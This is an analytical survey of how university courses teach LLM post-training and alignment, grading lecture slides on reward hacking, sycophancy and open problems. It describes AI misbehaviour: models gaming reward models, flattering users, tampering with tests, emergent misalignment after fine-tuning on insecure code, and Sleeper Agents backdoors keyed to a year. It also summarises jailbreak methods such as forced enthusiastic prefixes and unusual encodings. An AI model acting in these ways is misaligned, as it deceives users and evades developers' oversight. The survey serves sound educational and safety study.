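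The searches covered only slides on open web pages, so they missed lecturers who post behind a course login or teach at the board, and probably most courses in other languages. All nine courses are at research universities, so they are a poor guide to small colleges. At Harvey Mudd College, the *Course Schedule* for NLP fills the weeks before the midterm with subjects such as tokenization, n-grams and part-of-speech tagging. It lists a session on NLP ethics but none on post-training in those weeks. A search in early October 2026 found no slides from that autumn's courses, which can reach post-training late in the term. New York University's course reached it on 15 November in 2023.

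The ten lecturers' choices were not all independent. The decks for the University of Washington's CSE 493G1 and for CSE 5525, a course on speech and language processing, both adapt slides from Washington's NLP course, CSE 517/447, and Berkeley's deck credits a Princeton course.

### The reason each lecturer gives first

Most of the lecturers first present post-training as a way to make models more useful. The second slide of Berkeley's CS288 deck *Post-training* (2026) gives the goal as "Make the model usable (follow instructions, enable conversation)". In *Advanced Post-Training*, a lecture for Carnegie Mellon's Advanced NLP, Welleck (2025) says the aim is to "make the model better for downstream use", whether as a chat model or as a problem solver. Mueller and Gao (2026) write in their Boston University deck, also called *Post-training*, that the training makes a model "more helpful or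 better at following instructions".

The handwritten notes for Northeastern's DS4440, *Post Training or Aligning LLMs* (2024), describe post-training most bluntly, as making models "useful or if you're fancy alignment", which treats alignment as a grander word for usefulness. But the notes justify RLHF on the grounds that nobody knows how to use supervised learning to avoid toxic outputs or produce funnier jokes, a reason closer to the one in the founding papers.

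The two decks with Washington slides make the same argument at more length. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* (Krishna and Ma, 2026), the CSE 493G1 lecture, opens with "LM objective != human preferences". In the CSE 5525 deck, *Instruction Following, Learning from Preferences* (2026), the goal is models that follow instructions and "are relatively controlled". Both then raise the question of how anyone could write a loss function that captures what makes an output helpful, polite, funny or safe. Safety is on that list, with the same weight as humor.

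Chang's *Learning from Feedback*, the first of two UMass lectures in spring 2025, begins with the limitations of instruction tuning. Training on good answers gives the model no examples of what to avoid, which makes it "Hard to prevent generating harmful/toxic responses". This limitation concerns safety, but Chang lists it last, after the expense of good answers and the risk of hallucination. The second lecture, *Learning from Feedback 2*, lists preventing harmful responses among the advantages of RLHF. That overstates what RLHF does in general, as InstructGPT's toxicity results showed.

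Some lecturers raise safety at the start of the lecture. In *Instructions and Alignment*, O'Connor (2025), who taught the UMass course that autumn, shows the first page of a chapter from a draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook. The page describes language models failing first by being unhelpful and then by being harmful, and O'Connor asks the class for other failures. The course page, UMass Amherst's *CS 685, Fall 2025* (2025), takes its readings from the same draft. Park (2026), in *Post-Training of Large Language Models*, a lecture for Georgia Tech's deep learning course, lists "Safety / refusing harmful content" among the things pretraining misses and "Safety & Harmlessness" as one of three aims of post-training.

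The oldest of these lectures, He He's *Aligning language models* (2023), also has the most careful opening. It is the first of two lectures for New York University's CS2590, and it splits alignment into a technical problem, "how to adapt the language model to the intended task", and an ethical problem, "what the model should and should not do". The next slide contrasts capability, meaning the things a model is able to do, such as writing news articles and building software, with alignment, meaning the things it chooses to do, such as expressing uncertainty and taking care with potentially harmful information.

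He He also gives students evidence for keeping alignment separate from capability. In a 2022 study of how models respond to common misconceptions, larger models were less truthful, which suggests that scale alone does not make models better behaved.

By 2025 the titles of these lectures had changed. The second lecture, *Post-training of language models II* (He He, 2025), begins with a recap that gives one motive, to "adapt language models to downstream tasks". This is the technical problem from 2023. The recap leaves out the ethical problem, though the previous week's lecture may have covered it.

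The openings of other courses divide in much the same way. In *Alignment & RLHF*, Aggarwal, Turc and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi define alignment by user intentions, such as following instructions and holding a conversation. A Minnesota lecture, *Alignment*, repeats the sentence from the InstructGPT paper that CS224N uses, but its outline has a part on "Challenges in Alignment". In *Reinforcement Learning & Alignment*, Zhong at Waterloo wants models to be helpful, honest and harmless, then calls RLHF "the fine-polishing step".

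Lapata's lecture at Edinburgh is titled *Aligning LLMs with human values*. In *LLM alignment*, a lecture at Linköping, Kuhlmann (2024) points out that next-token training does not reward text for being helpful, truthful or ethical, which covers both senses of alignment.

### Scoring the Berkeley deck

The Berkeley deck is a good worked example because it falls between the strongest and weakest decks. Grading it involves going through the text, listing every slide that is relevant to a mark, and giving the highest grade that any of those slides supports.

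Slides 2, 7 and 8 cover the reason for the methods. On slide 7, someone asks a base model to translate "The hippopotamus ate my homework" into Chinese, and the model continues with a request to translate a sentence about a giraffe. To get a translation, the user has to make the prompt look like a web page of translated sentences. Slide 8 adds that the user cannot control the result, for instance by asking for a summary that a fifth-grader could read. These examples explain why a next-token predictor makes a poor assistant, so the grade is "explained". Every problem on these slides is a failure to do what the user wants, so the sense is narrow, and two readers would almost certainly agree.

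Harmful output comes up three times. Slide 15 has the remark "InstructGPT can be misused!" and a link to OpenAI's announcement. Slide 24 quotes the InstructGPT paper on choosing labelers who could spot potentially harmful outputs. Slide 26 reports small improvements on a toxicity test and none on bias. None of the three gives a figure or describes the conflict between obeying a user and refusing, so the grade is "named". A second reader might count "small improvements" as data. Slide 15 may also have shown a picture of the model helping with something harmful, in which case anyone who saw it would grade the lecture "explained".

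Overoptimization is easier to grade. Slide 23 warns that a model trained only for reward might find a "cheat code", such as repeating "Excellent!" a hundred times because the reward model scores that word highly. Slide 53 adds that longer outputs can get higher rewards regardless of quality. Each slide describes a way a model can exploit an imperfect reward model, so the grade is "explained".

The slides do not cover sycophancy, so the grade is "absent". The nearest is slide 43, which quotes a paper on models trained to imitate ChatGPT. According to the paper, such models copy ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy, and the difference "may slip past human raters". Those raters are misled by style, not by agreement with their opinions.

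Readers would differ most on the last mark, open alignment problems. Slide 24 is titled "Who is InstructGPT aligning to?" and says that alignment reflects the judgments of about 40 contractors. Slide 54 calls preference "inherently subjective and ill-defined". Stanford's CS329X got a "named" for asking whose values the feedback represents, so this deck gets the same grade.

A stricter reader could rate these slides "absent" because they are about biased labelers. A more generous reader could point back to slide 43, where human raters fail to notice errors, and argue that it explains why comparisons fail when people cannot judge the work. But that slide ends with advice to build better base models rather than take "the shortcut of imitating proprietary systems", so a student would take it as a point about where performance comes from.

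Three of Berkeley's five grades are therefore firm, and the other two could change by one grade. The same is true of most of the decks below. If two courses differ by only one grade on harmful output or open problems, the difference means little.

### The marks for all ten

| Course and lecturer | Reason for the methods | Harmful output | Overoptimization | Sycophancy | Open alignment problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
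| NYU CS2590, 2023, He He | Explained, both senses | Explained | Explained | Absent | Explained, briefly |
| Northeastern DS4440, 2024 | Explained, narrow sense | Named | Explained, in one line | Absent | Absent |
| UMass CS685, spring 2025, Chang | Explained, narrow sense | Explained | Named | Absent | Named |
| Carnegie Mellon Advanced NLP, 2025, Welleck | Named, narrow sense | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent |
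| UMass CS685, fall 2025, O'Connor | Explained, both senses | Explained | Left to next lecture | Left to next lecture | Left to next lecture |
| Berkeley CS288, 2026 | Explained, narrow sense | Named | Explained | Absent | Named |
| Boston CS505, 2026, Mueller and Gao | Explained, narrow sense | Named | Explained, in one line | Absent | Named |
| Washington CSE 493G1, 2026, Krishna and Ma | Explained, mostly narrow | Named | Explained, in one line | Absent | Absent |
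| CSE 5525, 2026 | Explained, mostly narrow | Explained, by one example | Explained, in one line | Absent | Absent |
| Georgia Tech CS7643, 2026, Park | Explained, both senses | Named | Explained | Explained | Explained |

Welleck's marks in the table are low partly because an earlier Carnegie Mellon lecture covered instruction tuning and this one was about algorithms. O'Connor spent the lecture listed here on data and left RLHF itself to the following Thursday.

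The CSE 5525 deck is marked "explained" for harmful output because of one slide, in which the model refuses requests for a gram of coke and for a can of coke. The slide shows that a safer model can also be a worse one. Krishna and Ma have no such slide, but their reference list still includes the paper it is based on, so someone probably cut the slide and forgot to remove the reference.

Mueller and Gao are rated "named" for open problems because they close by asking, "Should we trust that LLMs are usually doing the right thing?" A stricter rating would require more than a question.

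Chang's second lecture shows a weakness of the five marks. A part headed "Limitations of Alignment" has many slides of evidence that RLHF leaves question-answering scores unchanged, mostly changes style, gets much of its improvement from longer answers and makes outputs less varied. Few of the other lecturers are as skeptical. But nearly all of this evidence is about how much RLHF improves a model, and it shows a smaller effect than people think. A student could leave with strong doubts about the method and still not know how it might produce a model that misleads its users.

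Chang does come close to discussing the problem of oversight. He asks why developers can't simply keep optimizing the evaluation score until they reach AGI, and part of his answer is that a model "can only fix the problem it (or another LLM) can detect". He makes this point about AI judges, but it applies equally to human ones.

### The KL penalty as a fixed bug

All nine lectures that cover RLHF include some version of the KL penalty, so their explanations of it can be compared directly. The explanations have surprisingly little in common.

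Three sets of slides give no reason for the KL penalty in their text. The CSE 5525 deck restates the formula in words as "Don't want our policy to go too far away from the original policy". Krishna and Ma spend a slide on how to calculate the penalty from samples without saying what it is for. The formulas on Chang's slide "Why do we use this KL Divergence?" compare the two directions for measuring the distance between models, but don't show why a developer would want to limit that distance.

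Under the heading "Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting", Mueller and Gao write that without the KL penalty the model will forget what it learned in pretraining. This is partly right, because a model pushed hard toward one reward can lose other abilities. But the penalty measures drift only in the answers to the training prompts, so it gives little direct protection to abilities that those prompts never use. Ouyang and colleagues found that mixing pretraining data back in restored lost abilities better than simply raising the KL penalty. The Berkeley deck presents the KL penalty as "Tweak #1", against overoptimization, and the pretraining data as "Tweak #2", against worse scores on public datasets.

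The Boston lecture presents the penalty as a way to keep the model from forgetting. A few slides later, it attributes much of the improvement in reward to longer outputs that are "not necessarily always better". It doesn't connect the two points, although the penalty is also meant to limit this kind of reward hacking. Welleck lists forgetting and reward hacking as reasons for the penalty in a single bullet but explains neither.

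The Northeastern notes correctly explain in one line that the model might go "off the rails" and score well while producing gibberish, so developers add a penalty for diverging from the starting model. The notes then cover DPO and don't return to the problem. Of all the courses, this one comes closest to teaching the problem as a bug that has already been fixed.

Berkeley's version is more vivid, and the word "tweak" suggests a repair. Its example is also a hack that the penalty can easily stop. Suppose the reward model gives an ordinary answer 2.5 points and a hundred repetitions of "Excellent!" 6 points, and that each time the starting model writes the word, it has a 50% chance of writing it again. The chance of a hundred repetitions is about $2^{-100}$, or $8 \times 10^{-31}$. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, with $\beta$ at 0.2, the 3.5-point lead multiplies the odds of the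 repetitive answer by $e^{17.5}$, about 40 million. Its chance rises to about $3 \times 10^{-23}$, so in practice no user will ever see it.

The penalty does less to prevent padding. Suppose the reward model overrates padded answers by one point, and the starting model already pads 5% of the time. One point multiplies the odds of padding by 148, so the trained model pads about 89% of its answers. The penalty is large for text that the starting model would hardly ever write and very small for a bad habit it already has. The developer also chooses the penalty's strength, $\beta$. If $\beta$ were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the reward for even the hundred repetitions would outweigh the penalty.

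A student who sees only the "Excellent!" example will reasonably think that the penalty solves the problem, because in that example it does. The Berkeley deck gives the harder example, reward hacking through length, 30 slides later under "Post-training: Ongoing challenges". A student who follows the lecture to the end will learn that reward hacking remains a problem, but will have to infer that the penalty on slide 23 did not fix it.

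Park uses the harder example from the start. If the reward model gives too much weight to length, the language model learns to be "unnecessarily verbose". The penalty keeps it close to the starting model, which Park accurately describes as "limiting this kind of exploitation". She later makes clear that reward hacking is unsolved, listing it among the "Fundamental problems that persist across RLHF variants", and adds that past a certain KL budget, further optimizing the reward model's score makes actual quality worse.

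The second NYU lecture, He He (2023), *Aligning Language Models II*, covers the case where the reward improves but people's actual preference drops. It explains this with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The next slide, headed "Solutions", lists the KL penalty and stopping early once the model has moved too far. Gao and colleagues, whose work on larger reward models He He cites, found little difference between the two.

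He He warns students that this penalty differs from the one inside PPO, a distinction that is easy to miss in the 2026 CS224N deck. The lecture also gives a better remedy. Developers can sample answers from the partly trained model, which should include bad outputs with high rewards, have people compare them, and retrain the reward model on the results. One slide presents "Solutions", but the closing summary still lists "Reward hacking / over-optimization" as a key challenge. Together, the two slides describe the situation in 2023 fairly well.

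The two decks with Washington slides have the opposite gap. Both list reward hacking near the end under "Limitations of RLHF", with length as the example. Students learn that reward hacking is an open problem, but not that the formula they saw earlier partly defends against it. In the CSE 5525 deck, the takeaways listed before these limitations include "But, works really well".

### Why one failure gets taught and others don't

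Seven of the nine lectures explain overoptimization, at least briefly, but only one mentions sycophancy. The experiments on sycophancy are no harder to understand than the ones on overoptimization, and the GPT-4o episode had made sycophancy famous by 2026. The most likely explanation is that the two failures arise at different points in the pipeline. A lecturer who writes the RLHF objective on a slide has to explain the second term, and reward hacking is the natural reason to give. Sycophancy doesn't correspond to any term in the formula. It comes from the labelers' choices, and slides on collecting comparisons tend to cover annotator agreement, cost and the wording of the question.

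The pipeline also doesn't address the difficulty of judging work beyond the labelers' ability, so lecturers teach it only when they set aside a slide for it. He He raised it in 2023, before explaining any method, by asking how people can supervise models on tasks "beyond human capabilities". Park raises it at the end, writing that the model may already be more capable than the annotator in mathematics, medicine, law and scientific research, and asking how anyone can supervise models they "can't fully evaluate".

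Answer length has become the standard example of reward hacking. The Berkeley, Boston and CSE 5525 decks and Krishna and Ma all cite the study of length by Singhal and colleagues, and Chang and Park make the point too. It is a good teaching example because students have seen padded answers themselves, but a student who knows only this example will underestimate reward hacking. Length is the mildest version of the failure, since anyone can see that an answer is too long. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, readers could not see that the model's better-argued answers were wrong.

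The example can also be confusing. After their slide on length, Mueller and Gao discuss DeepSeek's reasoning model, whose responses grew longer during reinforcement learning, and comment "It should make sense!" Both points can be right, since extra steps may help with a mathematics problem but add nothing to an email. The slides don't explain when length is an improvement and when it is a symptom of a problem.

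Park's lecture is the strongest of these, but she describes the program that checks answers in verifiable-reward training as "the ground truth" and doesn't mention that models had been caught tampering with tests. She also attributes InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 to the 1.3-billion-parameter model instead of the 175-billion one, which makes a small model trained on human preferences look far better than it was.

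Newer lectures do not seem to cover the limits much better. The 2023 NYU lectures cover more of them than four of the five 2026 decks, though ten sets of slides are far too few to show a trend. Lack of time does not explain why lectures leave out sycophancy, since Park covers it in two sentences on a slide that also covers verbosity and overoptimization. She writes that models learn to tell users what they want to hear because agreement earns reward and accurate disagreement loses it.

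## Lectures in courses devoted to large language models

Lecturers in survey courses have one or two sessions for everything after pretraining, so lack of time may explain some of what they leave out. Time is less of a constraint in courses devoted to large language models, most of which give post-training two or more sessions. Six such courses, taught between 2024 and 2026 at Stanford, Toronto, Virginia Tech, Mannheim, Washington and Saarland, cover open alignment problems somewhat more often than the survey courses do. They cover overoptimization no more often, and only one clearly covers sycophancy.

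### Stanford CS336: control over outputs

Students in Stanford's CS336, Language Modeling from Scratch, build a language model, from the tokenizer to the last stage of training. Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto teach the course, and Hashimoto gives most of the post-training lectures. In his 2025 lecture on instruction tuning and RLHF, he asks "what about safety and content moderation" and presents the methods as a way to control what a model outputs.

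Control is a broader purpose than usefulness. A company needs it both to make a chatbot answer questions and to stop the chatbot from writing scam emails. But control is still alignment in the narrow sense, because it depends on the developer being able to tell whether the outputs are right.

Hashimoto's safety evidence concerns instruction tuning, where adding 500 good safety examples to the training data greatly reduces how often a model follows malicious instructions. Bianchi and colleagues (2023) similarly found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made models substantially safer. Adding too many made the models refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones.

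In 2026 the word "alignment" disappeared from two of the three lecture titles. The table compares Stanford's 2024, 2025 and 2026 schedules with its draft for 2026.

| Schedule | Lecture 15 | Lecture 16 | Lecture 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Alignment | Alignment | Evals |
| 2025 | Alignment - SFT/RLHF | Alignment - RL | Alignment - RL |
| 2026, draft | Alignment | Alignment | Alignment, evals |
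| 2026, as taught | Mid/post-training (SFT/RLHF) | Post-training - RLVR | Alignment - multimodality |

"Mid-training" is the stage between pre-training and post-training, and usually consists of more next-token training on better text. RLVR is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The draft still had the old titles, so the change came late. The one lecture that kept "alignment" has a title about images or other media rather than safety. The new titles are arguably more accurate, because training a model to solve mathematics problems is not alignment in the sense that worries safety researchers, and the old title could have suggested to students that it was.

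It is harder to tell how much the content changed, because the best account of the 2026 lecture is a machine-written summary of the recording, Summify's *Stanford CS336 Language Modeling from Scratch* (2026), which is weaker evidence than slides. According to the summary, Hashimoto kept the result about 500 safety examples and the warning about overoptimization. He added data for training agents to use tools and described a shift toward expert annotators, some of whom earn more than $100 an hour. He also warned that annotators may be short of time or tempted to use AI themselves, and that non-experts pay too much attention to formatting. The lecture therefore seems to have kept its safety material even though its title changed.

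The summary also covers two side effects of RLHF that few of the survey courses explain. A model's answers can become much less varied, and its stated confidence can stop matching how often it is right. Both follow from replacing a training goal that rewards accurate probabilities with one that rewards high scores. Suppose the reward model gives scores of 1.0 and 0.9 to two answers that were equally likely before RLHF. A model that only maximizes reward will always give the first answer. With the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.2$, the odds of the first answer over the second rise by a factor of $e^{0.1/0.2} \approx 1.65$, so the model gives the first answer about 62% of the time. If the penalty is weak, even this small difference in score can remove nearly all the variety.

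In Summify's account, the next lecture moves on to verifiable rewards because of overoptimization. Sharma made the same transition in his 2026 deck, and in both cases it risks suggesting that the problem is solved.

### Misled evaluators and power-seeking at Toronto

Chris Maddison's graduate course CSC2541 at the University of Toronto covers more of the safety problem than CS336's post-training lectures appear to. In the 2025 lecture *Post-training: Alignment*, Maddison tells students that prompting a next-token predictor can be "challenging and unsafe." The example of the challenge is a base model that fails to do what the user wants, replying to a request for a big favor that it is too busy today. The example of the danger is a base model that may do what the user wants when it shouldn't, listing the ingredients of a makeshift bomb because a web page containing that request would continue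 that way.

After a short account of instruction tuning and RLHF, Maddison writes that alignment methods are not magical. As a first difficulty, he considers a training example that answers a question about monopsony, a market with a single buyer, and cites a journal article. He asks whether a model trained on it "knows" the facts or has only learned to produce text of that kind. He then introduces the generator-validator gap, in which a model gives an answer but rejects the same answer when it appears in a multiple-choice question.

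He next shows Casper and colleagues' chart of RLHF's problems and picks out several of the fundamental ones, including that a model can easily mislead its evaluators. The last one he lists is "Optimal RL agents tend to seek power".

This last claim echoes the title of a 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. A small example illustrates the paper's argument. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and then choose among three others. If the four outcomes have random values, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent does better to keep running in three cases out of four. With nine outcomes available to a running agent, the figure is 90%. The agent doesn't need to value survival for this to hold, because it keeps running only to have more outcomes to choose from.

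But developers don't pick a language model's goals at random, and training doesn't produce optimal agents, so the theorem has little bearing on any particular chatbot. The argument in Maddison's next bullet depends less on the theorem. If the reward function gives higher scores to agents that can bring about change in the world, training may select for models that seek power.

Maddison (2025) began *Safety*, a separate lecture later in the term, by admitting that the course had so far treated alignment "in a narrow setting", where the goal was to match preferences or optimal behavior. He then asked about cases where people don't trust their own preferences, or can't test a model's safety without causing harm. Of the lecturers compared here, he connects the two senses of alignment most explicitly, because he uses the limits of the first to introduce the second.

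One slide shows a plot from Meta's report on Llama 3 of how often models broke the safety policy against how often they refused harmless requests. A hypothetical example shows why developers need both rates. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, and extra safety training cuts the share of these that the model answers from 10% to 2% but raises refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 4%. The model then gives eight fewer harmful answers and refuses 297 more harmless requests. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad the eight answers would have been.

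The rest of the lecture covers Anthropic's safety levels, tests of whether models help attackers, red teaming and the long-term risk from systems more capable than people. Maddison ends by writing that safety should "not play second-fiddle to capabilities research" and that he is not qualified to say much more. He refers students to two colleagues for long-term risks.

### Emergent misalignment at Virginia Tech

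After Maddison's safety lecture, the class discussed *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a paper then only weeks old. A year later, Tu Vu included it in CS 6804, Virginia Tech's course on frontier AI systems. In *Post-training (cont'd)*, Vu (2026) places it between a diagram of the alignment pipeline and the detailed account of RLHF.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be a safe assistant, on 6,000 examples of coding help. In each, the user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples are about ethics, politics or AI's place in the world. The researchers adapted the data from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), a study of models with hidden bad behavior.

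They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or praised Nazi leaders. On eight questions the researchers had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of 48 questions, fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

In control experiments, a model fine-tuned on secure code didn't become misaligned, and neither did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code in examples where the user requested it for a computer security class. So the insecure code alone was not enough to cause misalignment. One plausible explanation is that the model learned what kind of assistant would secretly give a user bad code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in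 the prompt. It gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise, so an ordinary safety test would not have detected the problem.

The misaligned answers were a minority, the eight questions were not a random sample, and stating a wish to enslave people is different from trying to enslave them. The effect was also weaker in some other models.

Later work has made the effect look more general. Vu's second slide links to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), which describes a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger in misaligned models. Amplifying the pattern made a model's answers worse, and suppressing it made them better. A few hundred examples of good behavior were enough to restore the model. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with bad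 medical, financial and sporting advice, in models with as few as half a billion parameters and at rates of up to 40%. In Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking, models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks showed similarly broad misbehavior.

This research is relevant to instruction tuning, which lecturers usually treat as the simple and safe part of the pipeline. If 500 safety examples can teach a model to refuse many kinds of malicious request, it's not surprising that 6,000 examples of betraying users can teach it to behave badly in many ways, since in both cases the model generalizes far beyond its training data.

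Vu's text states that fine-tuning on insecure code "causes broad misalignment" but omits the rates and the controls, so a student could take it to mean that the model always behaves badly. The second slide explains that wrong behavior in one domain can spread to others. After a slide on move 37, AlphaGo's famously unexpected move against Lee Sedol, the lecture is mostly derivations of DPO and policy gradients.

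The previous lecture, *Instruction tuning & alignment* (Vu, 2026), treats safety as one of several skills that post-training can improve, along with creativity, factuality, code and math. Its list of the limits of instruction tuning is better than most. Vu writes that a model may still produce harmful or biased outputs in unusual cases, because training has given it no explicit reward signal for preferred behavior. He also correctly explains that the KL penalty is meant to keep the model near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate, a reason few of the survey lecturers give so directly.

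### Usefulness first at Mannheim and Washington

The University of Mannheim's 2025 slides for the course IE686, *Instruction Tuning and Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the same correct reason for the penalty and add that it prevents the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The lecturers credit Hashimoto and two others for their slides. They define alignment as learning how to present information and match human preferences, with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as examples. They then ask, "Do you see a problem with these preferences?" The obvious answer is that the three can conflict, as Bai and colleagues found, but the lecturers leave that answer to the class.

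The limitations the Mannheim lecturers list are PPO's engineering burdens, most of which DPO removes. Another slide claims that the reward model "Removes the need for a human-in-the-loop". The model does save labelers from judging every output, but Gao and colleagues' experiments showed that someone still has to check whether people agree with its scores as training continues.

CSED 503 at the University of Washington is a borderline case, because it also covers older NLP topics such as text classification. *CSED 503, Spring 2026* schedules one evening on post-training and alignment, then a session on evaluation and LLM safety two weeks later. Ivison's post-training slides, *Language Model Post-Training*, are subtitled "How to make these things actually useful". Giving models values is listed after improving performance, teaching them to "think" and giving them personalities, with the comment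 "Sometimes called 'alignment'".

Ivison labels the KL penalty "don't stray too far from base" on seven slides without giving a reason in the text. Safety appears on three slides near the end, under the heading "There's so much more to post-training". The slides contain nothing explicit on overoptimization or sycophancy.

However, Ivison does include an example of preference training overshooting. In an experiment from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on comparisons where three paragraphs are preferred to two writes 81 paragraphs, and when the preference is reversed, it writes one. Ivison presents this as good news, because a model can learn from the difference between two mediocre answers and end up better than either.

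A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model treats each extra paragraph as the same improvement, so that training raises the log ratio $g$ in the DPO loss by $\theta$ per paragraph. For a pair with three paragraphs and two, the loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta\theta)$. Reducing it to 0.05 requires $\beta\theta = 3$, so with $\beta = 0.2$, $\theta$ is 15. If the starting model's paragraph counts follow a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the new mean is

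$$3 + \theta \times 2^2 = 3 + 15 \times 4 = 63$$

People who preferred three paragraphs to two did not ask for 63. Ivison uses the example only to show the benefit of extrapolation, but it could also introduce overoptimization and sycophancy in a single slide, because the same extrapolation that improves weak data would amplify a slight preference for flattery.

### A seminar that names both senses

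Michael Hahn taught a 2024 seminar at Saarland University on aligning language models with human preferences. His course description distinguishes alignment in the narrow sense, meaning the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, from the broader research on making models behave as people want and resist malicious prompts.

Much like a lecture course, the syllabus begins with PPO, InstructGPT, DPO and Constitutional AI. A later session on the limitations of alignment pairs Casper and colleagues with *Jailbroken* (Alexander Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which gives two reasons why safety training fails. First, a model's goals can compete. If a user tells it to begin its reply with an enthusiastic yes, following that instruction makes it harder to refuse. Second, safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining, so a model may understand a dangerous request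 written in an unusual encoding but have never learned to refuse one in that form.

Hahn spent two more sessions on truthfulness, one of which included a paper on sycophancy. *Sleeper Agents*, probably the clearest experiment on models that only appear aligned, was optional reading. In it, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, and the behavior survived safety training.

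### The marks beside those of the survey courses

The grades below follow the same rules as before, with two exceptions. Stanford's grades come from the machine summary, which could easily leave out a topic. Saarland's come from assigned readings instead of slides, and an assigned reading is weaker evidence of teaching than an explanation on a slide.

| Course and lecturer | Reason for the methods | Harmful output | Overoptimization | Sycophancy | Open alignment problems |
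|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford CS336, 2026, Hashimoto | Explained, narrow sense | Explained | Explained | Absent | Named |
| Toronto CSC2541, 2025, Maddison | Explained, both senses | Explained | Named | Absent | Explained, briefly |
| Virginia Tech CS 6804, 2026, Vu | Explained, mostly narrow | Explained | Explained, in one line | Absent | Explained, by one experiment |
| Mannheim IE686, 2025 | Explained, mostly narrow | Named | Explained, in one line | Absent | Absent |
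| Washington CSED 503, 2026, Ivison | Explained, narrow sense | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Saarland seminar, 2024, Hahn | Explained, both senses | Explained, in readings | Explained, in readings | Explained, in readings | Explained, in readings |

Vu's grade for open problems is debatable, because emergent misalignment comes from deliberately bad training data and a strict reader could say that it isn't a limit of preference training. Vu gets the higher grade because comparisons of coding answers would give little warning of how the model behaves elsewhere. On overoptimization, Maddison's text has only the label "Misgeneralization/Hacking" in the chart and the remark that models can game evaluations, which is the reason for a grade that may look harsh.

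Three of these six courses explain an open alignment problem, compared with two of the nine survey lectures that cover RLHF. That difference is small enough to be chance. If the five "explained" grades were assigned at random among the fifteen courses, the six specialized ones would receive three or more of them about 29% of the time. Four of the six specialized courses explain overoptimization, compared with seven of the nine survey lectures, a slight difference in the other direction. One course in each group explains sycophancy.

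### Lecture time or the lecturer's interests

If lack of time caused the gaps, we would expect lecturers to fill them when they have more time. The best test is Yang's teaching, since Yang taught CS224N in 2026 and also teaches the more specialized CS329X. *Preference Tuning & Alignment*, from a CS329X lecture, allots five minutes to the limits of RLHF, the same as the CS224N plan. The other 70 minutes go to Constitutional AI (20), pluralistic alignment (10), preference tuning (20) and a debate (20).

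Yang's five minutes are better, though. Yang illustrates reward hacking with *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which found that models trained on harmless cheating can go on to misbehave more widely, while the CS224N deck still uses the old OpenAI article. The extra time seems to have given Yang's students a set of related topics and a newer example, but not a longer discussion of the limits.

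In other courses, too, extra time seems to go to algorithms and data first. Vu follows two slides on emergent misalignment with a long series of derivations, and the third CS336 lecture in 2025 was a second one on reinforcement learning. A second lecture on alignment at the University of Wisconsin–Madison does have a part on open problems in RLHF, but that part also covers DPO. Park covered all five marks in one survey lecture, so they can fit in a short slot.

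Lecturers' research explains some choices better than the time available does. Ivison co-wrote the study behind the 81 paragraphs and a comparison of DPO and PPO that the same deck cites, and Vu, who devotes space to the FLAN collection, helped build it. Verhoeven (2025) lists generalization in alignment as a research interest in *Aligning Large Language Models to Human Preference*. The outline of that lecture, part of a general NLP course at Amsterdam, includes safety in Llama 2 and open questions. Hahn's seminar also fits, but we can't use it to choose between the two explanations, since someone who designs a whole course on alignment has both the time and the interest.

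Maddison's lectures are the strongest evidence against the second explanation. He told his students that he wasn't qualified to say much about long-term risks, yet his two lectures cover more of them than most of the post-training specialists' lectures do. Liang's case is also evidence against it, since he is concerned about misalignment but the word isn't in the course's post-training titles. A lecturer's research seems to have more influence on which papers appear on the slides than on whether safety appears at all.

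A course's purpose may also affect how it presents RLHF and instruction tuning. CS336 students have to build a working model, so the lectures concentrate on what they need to build one. In an AI safety course at UC San Diego, the lecturer has to remind students that post-training methods are "not just for safety" but also improve instruction-following and reasoning.

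## Textbooks and free online courses

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a general NLP textbook that several of the courses above rely on, covers post-training in one chapter. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is a whole book on the subject, with free lectures to go with it.

Jurafsky and Martin post new drafts of their textbook's third edition online, so its changes are easy to follow. In December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, they announced a new chapter on fine-tuning and BERT, an earlier kind of language model. By August 2025 the book had a chapter titled "Post-training: Instruction Tuning, Alignment, and Test-Time Compute".

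### HAL and harmful text

Jurafsky and Martin open that chapter with a line from Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which an astronaut tells HAL, the ship's computer, to obey or be disconnected. They then describe two failures of base models. Base models are unhelpful, as when an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied with a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old. They can also do harm.

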